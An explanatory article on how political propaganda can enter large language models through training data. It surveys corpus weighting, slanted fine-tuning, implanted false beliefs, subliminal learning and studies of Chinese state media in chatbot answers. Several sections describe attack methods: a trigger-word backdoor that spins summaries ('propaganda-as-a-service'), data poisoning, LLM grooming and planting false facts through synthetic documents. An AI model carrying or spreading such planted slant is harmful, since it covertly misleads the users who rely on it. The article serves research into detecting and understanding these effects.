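# Propaganda through the training data of generative AI

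## How a language model learns, and where political content can enter

Propaganda through training data is the attempt to influence what people believe by influencing the text that large language models learn from. These models are the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look up facts, summarise news and ask for advice, sometimes about politics, religion or history. The answers depend on the texts the developer collected, the examples and ratings later used to refine the model, and whatever the chatbot receives or fetches while it answers. Developers, governments and outside groups can all affect this material, and it can also be slanted because a society's writing happens to favour one side.

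### From a body of text to a chatbot

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. These pieces, whole words or fragments of words, go by the name of tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a computer adjusts the parameters so as to make the following sum as large as possible over the training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns:

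Σ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ, …, xᵢ₋₁ ; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, the tokens after the bar are the k tokens that precede xᵢ, and θ stands for the parameters. The sum grows when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for truth or fairness, so if the newspapers in a corpus mostly call an uprising a "riot" and seldom a "revolution", the best-scoring parameters will favour "riot" in similar sentences.

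A language model's developers decide what goes into its corpus. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit laboratory, publishes its decisions in full, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The developers started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, including web pages and academic papers. They removed duplicates, set the proportion of each source, and repeated documents they rated as better. The model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this mixture, and then from another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The developers made these choices for technical reasons, but a developer with political aims could use the same controls.

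Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start post-training with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, here questions with example answers. They then reward the outputs that people or automatic checks rate higher. The amount of data is modest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose post-training stage followed most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs of better and worse ones.

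Those 2.1 million examples would amount to less than 0.05% of the pretraining text, even at a thousand tokens each. But their size is a poor guide to their influence. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points out that post-training strongly affects how a model behaves with users. Another model often writes the examples, so a slant in one company's model may pass into another company's.

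The finished chatbot has two further inputs, and neither changes the model itself. Retrieval fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the chatbot before the user's first message. A change to this prompt can take effect within minutes, as in 2025, when an altered prompt led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to raise South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

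### Who can act at each point

| | Developer | Government with power over the developer | Outsider who publishes text | Society with one-sided writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Picks, filters and repeats sources | Can require or forbid sources, and can fill the press with its own text | Can put pages where web crawlers will find them | Supplies the bulk of the text |
| Post-training | Commissions example answers and ratings | Can demand approved answers | Has little access, except through public datasets and user feedback | Shapes what raters take for granted |
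| Retrieval | Chooses the search tool and ranks sites | Can block or promote sites | Can publish pages that match likely questions | Leaves few pages to fetch on neglected subjects |
| System prompt | Writes it, unless another company runs the chatbot | Can demand particular instructions | Has no access without a break-in | Has no direct effect |

An outsider therefore has two main routes, the corpus and retrieval. Data poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change the model. LLM grooming is a looser term for publishing large amounts of text online so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it. A new web page can affect retrieval as soon as a search tool lists it, and its effect ends when the page disappears. Text in a pretraining corpus has no effect until a new model is trained on it, but its influence is then hard to remove because developers avoid repeating pretraining, which is expensive.

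Outsiders can rarely check what data a model was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models, and that disclosure of training data is limited and inconsistent. Trade secrets are part of the reason. A researcher who finds one-sided answers in a closed model often cannot tell whether the slant was deliberate or an accident of what was on the web.

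### Propaganda, persuasion, slant and conversion

That difficulty matters because intention is part of the usual definition of propaganda. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends. A model has a slant if its answers consistently favour one side, whether or not anyone intended it. If a model favours one party because that party's supporters write more, it has a slant, but nobody has made propaganda by the paper's definition, even though the effect on a reader could be identical.

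Propaganda need not be false. Klincewicz and colleagues give the example of a news outlet that reports offences by white citizens as "crime" and offences by Black citizens as "Black crime". Each report may be accurate, but the labels draw attention to race only when the offender is Black. A language model could learn this labelling from accurate reports, and fact-checking them would not remove it.

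Persuasion is the wider term for influence on attitudes or behaviour. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), it can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, whereas manipulation often works covertly. Researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Slanted answers are hard to classify because the user can weigh every argument on the screen but cannot see which arguments the training made less likely to appear.

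Conversion means a lasting change from one set of convictions to another. Someone whose support for a tax rises from 50 to 53 on a 100-point scale has been persuaded a little but not converted.

### How this differs from mass-produced propaganda

Much of the public discussion concerns a different use of AI: propagandists using chatbots to write posts, articles or scripts. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) notes that models can do this in dozens of languages at marginal cost. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about the practice around the 2024 elections. The Indian influencers and consultants among them mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and AI made their work more efficient. They often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

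Such a propagandist still has to find an audience, and the *International AI Safety Report* observes that getting content to people often costs more than producing it. Influence through training data can reach an audience that already exists (ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in 2025) and whose members ask the questions themselves. But an outsider has less control over the message than the author of a targeted post. The model may paraphrase it, set it beside opposing views or never produce it, and the outsider cannot tailor it to particular readers. A developer faces fewer of these limits.

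### An early experiment

Concern about slanted models predates ChatGPT. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) warned of "propaganda-as-a-service", in which an attacker builds made-to-order models that put a chosen spin on a chosen subject. They treated propaganda as biased speech, whether true or false. Their models were designed to behave normally until a particular name, the trigger, appeared in the input, and then to slant the output while keeping it plausible. Summaries suit this attack because an article has many acceptable summaries, and an attacker can favour the flattering ones.

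In the main experiment they trained a small summarising model on 204,045 BBC articles with reference summaries. They also made copies of the articles, replacing a name with the trigger, usually the word "Bolshevik". A second model, trained on Yelp reviews to tell positive from negative text, rated the summariser's output during training. The training adjusted the summariser to stay close to the reference summary and, whenever the trigger was present, to produce text that the second model rated positive. Further terms in the calculation discouraged any change of tone when the trigger was absent.

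The share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65% for articles with the trigger and stayed at 40% for articles without it. Accuracy, measured by a standard score for word overlap with the reference summaries, fell only slightly, from 41.7 to 40.2. However, the model that judged whether summaries were positive had also guided the training, so the summariser may have reached 65% partly by adapting to that model's quirks.

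Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested whether the spin would pass to models that other people trained. When they added about 80,000 spun summaries to a clean training set, the new model gave positive summaries 54% of the time. When they spun a pretrained model and then trained it to summarise using clean articles, the figure was 48%. Further clean training of an already spun summariser reduced the figure to 45%, about four points above the level before the spin was added. Later training can remove most of a slant, at least in a model with 140 million parameters, far fewer than the 32 billion in the larger Olmo 3 model.

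The attacker in the main experiment controlled the training process, unlike someone who only publishes web pages. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrasted their method with training on a biased corpus, which requires a large amount of text that already expresses the desired view. They measured the tone of the output and left its effect on readers to future work.

### The chain from text to belief

For text in a corpus to change what people believe, a whole series of things has to happen:

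1. Someone chooses or plants one-sided text, or a society produces it without a plan.
2. The text enters the corpus, past filters and the removal of duplicates. A page copied ten thousand times may count only once.
3. Training on it shifts the model.
4. The shift survives post-training.
5. It appears in answers to questions that people really ask.
6. Those answers reach users.
7. The users' views change.
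8. The change lasts.

Retrieval skips the second, third and fourth steps, and a system prompt skips them too.

Persuasion researchers have long reasoned this way. The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps, from exposure to a message through understanding and agreement to making the new position part of oneself. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* describes a campaign as no stronger than its weakest link. In *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, Huhman, Heitzler and Wong (2004) applied the idea to an American campaign for physical activity among children. They reasoned that a campaign needs very high exposure to produce a measurable effect on a population, because some of the audience drops out at every stage.

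For the last three steps, a simple product gives the size of the result:

average lasting shift = share of users exposed × shift per exposed user × share of the shift that persists

Suppose, for example, that 20% of a chatbot's users receive slanted answers about a proposed law, that their support for it rises by an average of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of this rise remains months later. The average lasting shift among all users is 0.20 × 3 × 0.40 = 0.24 points. Among a million users, the same average would result if everyone moved by 0.24 points, which would be too little to notice in any one person, or if 2,400 people went from complete opposition to complete support and nobody else moved.

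Multiplying the averages also assumes that the three quantities are unrelated. The people who ask most about a law may hold the firmest views on it, in which case the product overstates the effect. Repeated exposure could make the actual effect larger than the estimate, as could users who pass on what they read. Competing sources may cancel part of the shift.

Exposure is the easiest of the three quantities to neglect. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, notes that experimenters in health research usually hand participants the message, and so learn little about whether anyone would have picked it up. Experiments that assign people to talk with a persuasive chatbot have the same gap. They estimate the shift per exposed user but not the share of users exposed, which depends on what people ask in ordinary use and which answers they get.

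## How training text becomes a political position in a model

Researchers can test whether one-sided text shifts a model's political position, and whether the shift survives post-training, without recruiting human readers. They can compare the model's answers with the text it learned from, or train a model on altered text and ask the same questions again.

### The weights in the training objective

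Written document by document, the pretraining objective uses the same log probabilities as before with the sign reversed, so that better predictions give a smaller loss. Let ℓ(d; θ) be the loss on document d, the sum of −log P over all its tokens. Training then makes the following total as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σ w_d · ℓ(d; θ)

The weight w_d is the number of times document d appears in training, so a weight of 0 leaves the document out. Rewriting a document changes its tokens but not its weight. Designing a corpus therefore means deciding which documents to include, how many times to include each one and how to word it.

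Suppose that a corpus contains 400 sentences about an uprising, each with either "riot" or "revolution" at the same point. A government newspaper supplies 100 of them and writes "riot" in 90. Independent papers supply the other 300 and write "riot" in 60. If q is the model's probability for "riot", the loss at that word is

−150 log q − 250 log(1 − q)

and it is smallest when q = 150/400, or 37.5%. The best probability is simply the weighted share of sentences that use the word. Each of the following changes would raise it:

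| Change to the corpus | "Riot" sentences / all sentences | Best probability of "riot" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 / 400 | 37.5% |
| Add a new outlet with 200 sentences, all using "riot" | 350 / 600 | 58.3% |
| Leave out the independent papers | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Count the government newspaper three times | 330 / 600 | 55% |
| Rewrite half of the independent papers' "revolution" sentences | 270 / 400 | 67.5% |

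A real model departs from this arithmetic because the surrounding text often reveals the source. If the newspaper's name appears at the top of the page, the model minimizes its loss by giving "riot" a probability of 90% there and 20% elsewhere, and tripling the newspaper's weight hardly changes either figure. A source's weight matters most when the prompt doesn't indicate any source, as with a user's plain question. The parameters that produce "riot" also help to predict thousands of other words, so changing one source's weight can alter answers on subjects that the source never mentioned.

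### The political make-up of real corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* estimates the political balance of the training data for three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose corpora barely overlap. It samples roughly 145,000 to 474,000 English documents per dataset and leaves out datasets of code and mathematics. Two language models together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On American news articles that people had already rated, the pair recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the study may understate the left-leaning share.

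| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

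More than 93% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with the widest margin in the post-training data. The table shows the share of documents, but the training objective is computed over tokens, so a few long right-leaning books could outweigh many short left-leaning posts.

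The study then scored data and models on the same eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A separate language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The tested models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times per statement across 72 wordings. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a dataset's stances and those of the model trained on it averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers.

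A correlation of 0.88 does not establish that the data produced the stances, because the four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon2's stances would therefore probably match Olmo's corpus almost as well as its own. The study describes its result as an association. To test for cause, researchers have to change the data and hold everything else fixed. They have done this with extra pretraining on Chinese state news and, more often, with fine-tuning, which costs far less.

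### How slant spreads from one topic to others

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The researchers had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers about one topic, all leaning the same way. They removed training questions that touched on any of the other five topics, and scored the models' new answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

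The slant still spread to other topics. GPT-3.5 moved strongly to the right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Training Llama-2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender pushed its scores on the economy and race close to −1. The effect persisted when 1,000 slanted answers made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data. However, 100 right-leaning answers about gender hardly changed Llama-2's position on immigration. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the scoring could have rewarded a partisan style of writing. But the models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass, a public questionnaire with its own scoring method.

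Chen and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write each answer from a left-leaning or right-leaning perspective without naming it, so the slant was deliberate even where it was not obvious. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used material that a company might choose for an ordinary product. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. One version of the data favoured free markets and another favoured government intervention.

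On unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the market-friendly version moved the model to the right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interventionist version moved it to the left by 0.17. Fifty answers giving workplace advice that emphasized diversity and inclusion had nearly the same effect as the interventionist version. Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics, but on other subjects it moved the model much less than fine-tuning did.

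Several of their results are evidence that the model had not adopted a complete ideology. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics raised the model's score for extreme content from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right answers, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left ones. Some of the change may therefore be a general loss of restraint. The market-friendly model also chose "right" over "left" slightly more often when asked about physical directions, which looks more like word association than politics. On a standard set of opinion-survey questions, the shifts went in the expected directions but were small. They were also smaller in a second model, Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

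Training a model on a cultural preference does not always push its politics in a clear direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports on two versions of the model Qwen2.5-32B, one fine-tuned to support "coastal" sports teams and the other to support "southern" ones. Both gave less settled answers to nine political questions than the original model, and some answers changed considerably. But the two versions answered most questions similarly, and neither became clearly liberal or conservative.

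One likely reason for the spread is that certain opinions tend to appear together in human writing. Someone who argues for lower taxes is more likely than average to argue for stricter policing, and learning such patterns helps a model predict text. Graham and colleagues suggest that their model inferred an identity from the economics answers and applied it to other topics, though they leave the cause open.

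Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism inside four smaller models. For each of six topics, they made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model and compared the activity of the two versions' neurons, the small computing units inside the network. About 4% of neurons differed in activity between the versions on all six topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved to the right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons that differed on only one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

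Freezing the shared neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread between topics by 20% on average. This is evidence that the neurons contribute to the spread, but most of it must have another cause.

### Changing whom a model agrees with

Questionnaires show which statements a model endorses, but a slant can also affect how it responds to the person asking. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) simulated users who argued with a model for five turns about propositions from the Political Compass, and counted how often the model ended by endorsing the user's argument without serious reservation.

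In one version of the experiment, left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it expands the state. The models endorsed the left-wing user's argument 13.6 percentage points more often after statistical adjustment, a gap that agreement with the position alone cannot explain.

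The researchers then took 52,304 encyclopedia articles that exist in two versions, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, which xAI generates with its Grok model. They fine-tuned separate copies of the same models on each version and repeated the debates. Qwen3-8B favoured left-wing over right-wing users by 13.1 points after training on the Wikipedia articles, but favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points after training on the Grokipedia ones. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia.

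The copies differed only in the articles they were trained on, so the articles caused the change. The experiment is also a realistic case of rewriting, since the subjects stayed the same and only the text about them changed. However, it does not separate the effect of the political content from the effects of style, length and choice of sources, which may also differ between the two encyclopedias. The models were trained on the articles last, so the same articles might have much less effect as a small part of a pretraining corpus.

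### Implanted beliefs

Political positions also rest on claims about what happened, such as who fired first or whether an election was fair. A model might only repeat a false claim, or it might use the claim when it reasons about other things. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for this difference. It defines a model as believing a claim to the extent that the model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it under challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. The definition makes no assumption about consciousness.

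Their main method was to have a language model write thousands of varied documents, including news stories, academic papers and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. Most of the 24 false claims they implanted were plausible, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Others contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

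The model applied the plausible claims to related tasks. When asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, it relied on the higher temperature. It usually kept to the claim when told that its training had included something false, and through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In a test on Qwen3-32B, reasoning longer before answering made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic science were much less robust.

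When claims were supplied only through the prompt, the model applied them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training can make a model take facts in its prompt more seriously, but that the model still abandons them under challenge more readily than one trained directly on documents about them. A slant in the weights may therefore be harder for a sceptical user to dislodge than one in the system prompt.

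Training on varied documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of the claim. Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that, when documents conflict, models tend to follow the more frequent claim or the source that looks more trustworthy. Both tendencies would help a government that can place its account of an event in many respectable-looking outlets.

However, an ideology includes connected beliefs and judgements about what is right, and Slocum and colleagues tested neither. Their results apply most directly to propaganda about particular events, especially obscure ones where little else in the training data contradicts the false account. They also devoted half of the training data to a single claim, which few people could do.

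### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could inspect the content of the text used in all these experiments. In 2025 Cloud and others reported that a preference can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt stating that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filter out any output that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model without that prompt, on the remaining lists. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal after this training.

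The cause is still in dispute. Zur and others propose that a model's internal calculations tie "owl" to certain unrelated tokens, so raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. The teacher would then produce some numbers slightly more often, and training the student on those numbers would make "owl" more likely.

Researchers have also disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters, and that it depended heavily on context. One student model named the wolf in 98% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% without a system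 prompt.

Feng and colleagues have since shown that the transfer does not require LoRA. When students were trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the one with the smallest LoRA add-on chose the cat 87% of the time, while the one with full fine-tuning chose it 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Developers may train on far more data than a laboratory experiment uses, so a failure to transfer on a small dataset is weak evidence that a preference won't transfer in practice.

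The closest these experiments come to ideology is a preference for a country, a religion or a politician. In a variant that Feng and colleagues also studied, the teacher answers everyday questions under a system prompt that favours the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and filters remove answers that refer to the favoured subject. Students still pick up the preference. However, later work found that people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in these answers, which makes them less neutral than number lists.

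More complex content has proved harder to transmit. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that the ordinary method transferred animal preferences in only one of four models and failed for whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans". When they altered the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving it a prompt, the probability of the target statements rose in all four students, though it remained low.

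The practical concern is synthetic data, since developers now use models to write much of their training material. If the model that writes the data has a preference, a model trained on that data may pick it up even after every visible mention is removed. The risk is greatest when both models share the same original model, because transfer between different models is weak. These results do not show that a whole political outlook can pass through lists of numbers.

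### Does post-training override pretraining?

One could accept these findings and still doubt that the pretraining corpus matters much. Most of the experiments used fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining, and developers put every commercial model through extensive post-training. If post-training settles a model's politics, the slant of the original corpus has little effect.

Several findings support the sceptic. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies, mostly about American politics, in which models leaned further left after post-training than before it. Some of this shift may be unintentional. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Fulay and others (2024) in which training for truthfulness strengthened left-leaning tendencies in larger models. The fine-tuning experiments also support the sceptic,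 since training on a few hundred answers, or one set of encyclopedia articles, can change a slant that trillions of tokens helped to form.

A 2023 study by Shangbin Feng and others, cited in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, traced political bias from pretraining corpora into the tasks that models later performed. More recently, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. The base model's stances already pointed in the same direction as the finished assistant's, and post-training mostly strengthened them. The correlation between data and model was 0.91 at the end of pretraining and rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers.

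Base models are difficult to question, however, because they are trained to continue text rather than answer questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an earlier base version of Olmo answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points across questions. After post-training, the average was 50% but the standard deviation was 41 points, so the model now gave definite answers in both directions. A base model that looks neutral may be failing to respond to the question, and post-training may bring out positions the model had already learned.

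The Olmo 3 result does not resolve the question either, because the model's post-training data leaned in the same direction as its pretraining data, and more heavily. Post-training did not reverse the slant, but nobody had tried to reverse it. When researchers did train against the existing slant, as with the Grokipedia articles, the later training overrode it.

The evidence suggests that pretraining does leave a political trace, but it supports a weaker form of the objection, that whoever trains the model last can usually change its slant. Later training on neutral data is less certain to remove the slant. Planted preferences can fade in post-training, but when Graham and colleagues mixed their left-leaning economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, about half of the leftward shift remained. The same approach removed most of the rightward shift. In both cases the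 model was trained on the ordinary data alongside the slanted answers rather than after them. A cleaner test would give identical post-training to models trained on opposite corpora and check whether their answers still differed.

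## State media in training data and its effect on answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues ran a small version of that test with real propaganda in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They gave the same post-training to copies of one model, each already trained on different Chinese texts. The copies still answered questions about the Chinese government differently.

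That experiment is one of six studies in the paper. Together they trace state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects, from web pages to a corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. The researchers concede that each study alone could have a more innocent explanation, and they base their argument on how well the six fit together.

### Scripted news in a public corpus

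China is a convenient case because researchers can trace some of the state's text to its origin. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers print, including commercial ones. Some members of the team had earlier identified 530,694 such articles from 2012 to 2022. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news.

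They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, which contains almost 190 million Chinese documents. They counted every run of five consecutive words in each document and compared the counts with a standard measure, cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times run i occurs in the first and second document. The result is 0 if the documents have no run in common and 1 if they have the same runs in the same proportions. Two documents with 500 different runs each, 100 of them shared, score 100/500, or 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted any pair that scored at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged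 that this was true of 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was close to this average for pages about football or the weather, but between 3.3% and 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A developer who looked only at the overall share would underestimate how much of the political text comes from the state.

The researchers also note that documents matching the state's text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1. That ratio includes copies of the state's text on other sites but leaves out copies of Wikipedia's. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

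Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages shared passages with official articles rather than reprinting them whole, probably because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. Removing every known government and news site from the corpus would therefore leave most of this text in place.

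### Memorised phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of state text in the output of their models. Language models can reproduce a small part of their training text word for word, especially text that occurs many times. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn the continuation into the real ending.

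Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. Their rates for ordinary web phrases were no higher. The researchers chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise, so these percentages do not measure how much state media the companies' training data contains.

Some of the phrases are strings of party slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", which a model could have learned from critics or scholars quoting them. The researchers therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had carried. The models reproduced some of these too, and a model is less likely to have learned a whole passage from someone quoting it.

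### Training a model on scripted articles

Memorisation is evidence that a model has seen a text, but not that the text changed its answers. For the third study the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had learned very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
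- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without the pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text.

The ordinary pages control for the effect of learning more Chinese, and the unscripted articles control for the effect of reading Chinese news on similar subjects. Each set had 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They fine-tuned all the copies on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, then asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the one more favourable to China.

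If the extra pretraining had no effect, the new copy would give the answer more favourable to China in about 50% of these comparisons. After 6,400 scripted articles, it did so in almost 80%. The other two sets also raised the percentage, but by less. These percentages don't measure how far an answer moved, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

Some answers did reverse. The table summarises the replies to two of the questions, translated from Chinese, after 64,000 documents.

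| Extra pretraining | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
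| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |

On the first question, the copy trained on scripted articles denied the charge in the party's own vocabulary, while the copy trained on ordinary Chinese pages answered almost as the original model did. The contrast was less clear on the second question, where the copy trained on ordinary pages answered more favourably than the original. It also referred to a multi-party system, which is a poor description of a state that one party leads. Single answers vary a good deal, so the rate across all 144 questions is better evidence.

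The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. In that order, these languages share fewer and fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones.

As with the Grokipedia articles, the model learned from the slanted text late in its training, which probably enlarged the effect. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. The same articles would probably affect a commercial model less, because commercial developers post-train their models far more heavily. But the main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

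### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader or whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated every answer into the other language so that a rater could compare two texts in one language without knowing which was the original.

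Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about other countries. The team had registered the design before the experiment, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

A larger audit used language models as judges and covered six countries. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese question was the more favourable one in these shares of comparisons:

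| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus, 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

The gap was wider in the larger model both times, so greater capability did not remove it. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom.

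Researchers' questions may differ from what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for their transcripts. It added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, often for school or work, and 29 wanted a fact or an opinion. Someone who needs a school essay in the official style may want the slant, and may not be persuaded by it. WildChat's conversations come from a free research chatbot whose users are an unusual group, so these figures could be quite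 different elsewhere.

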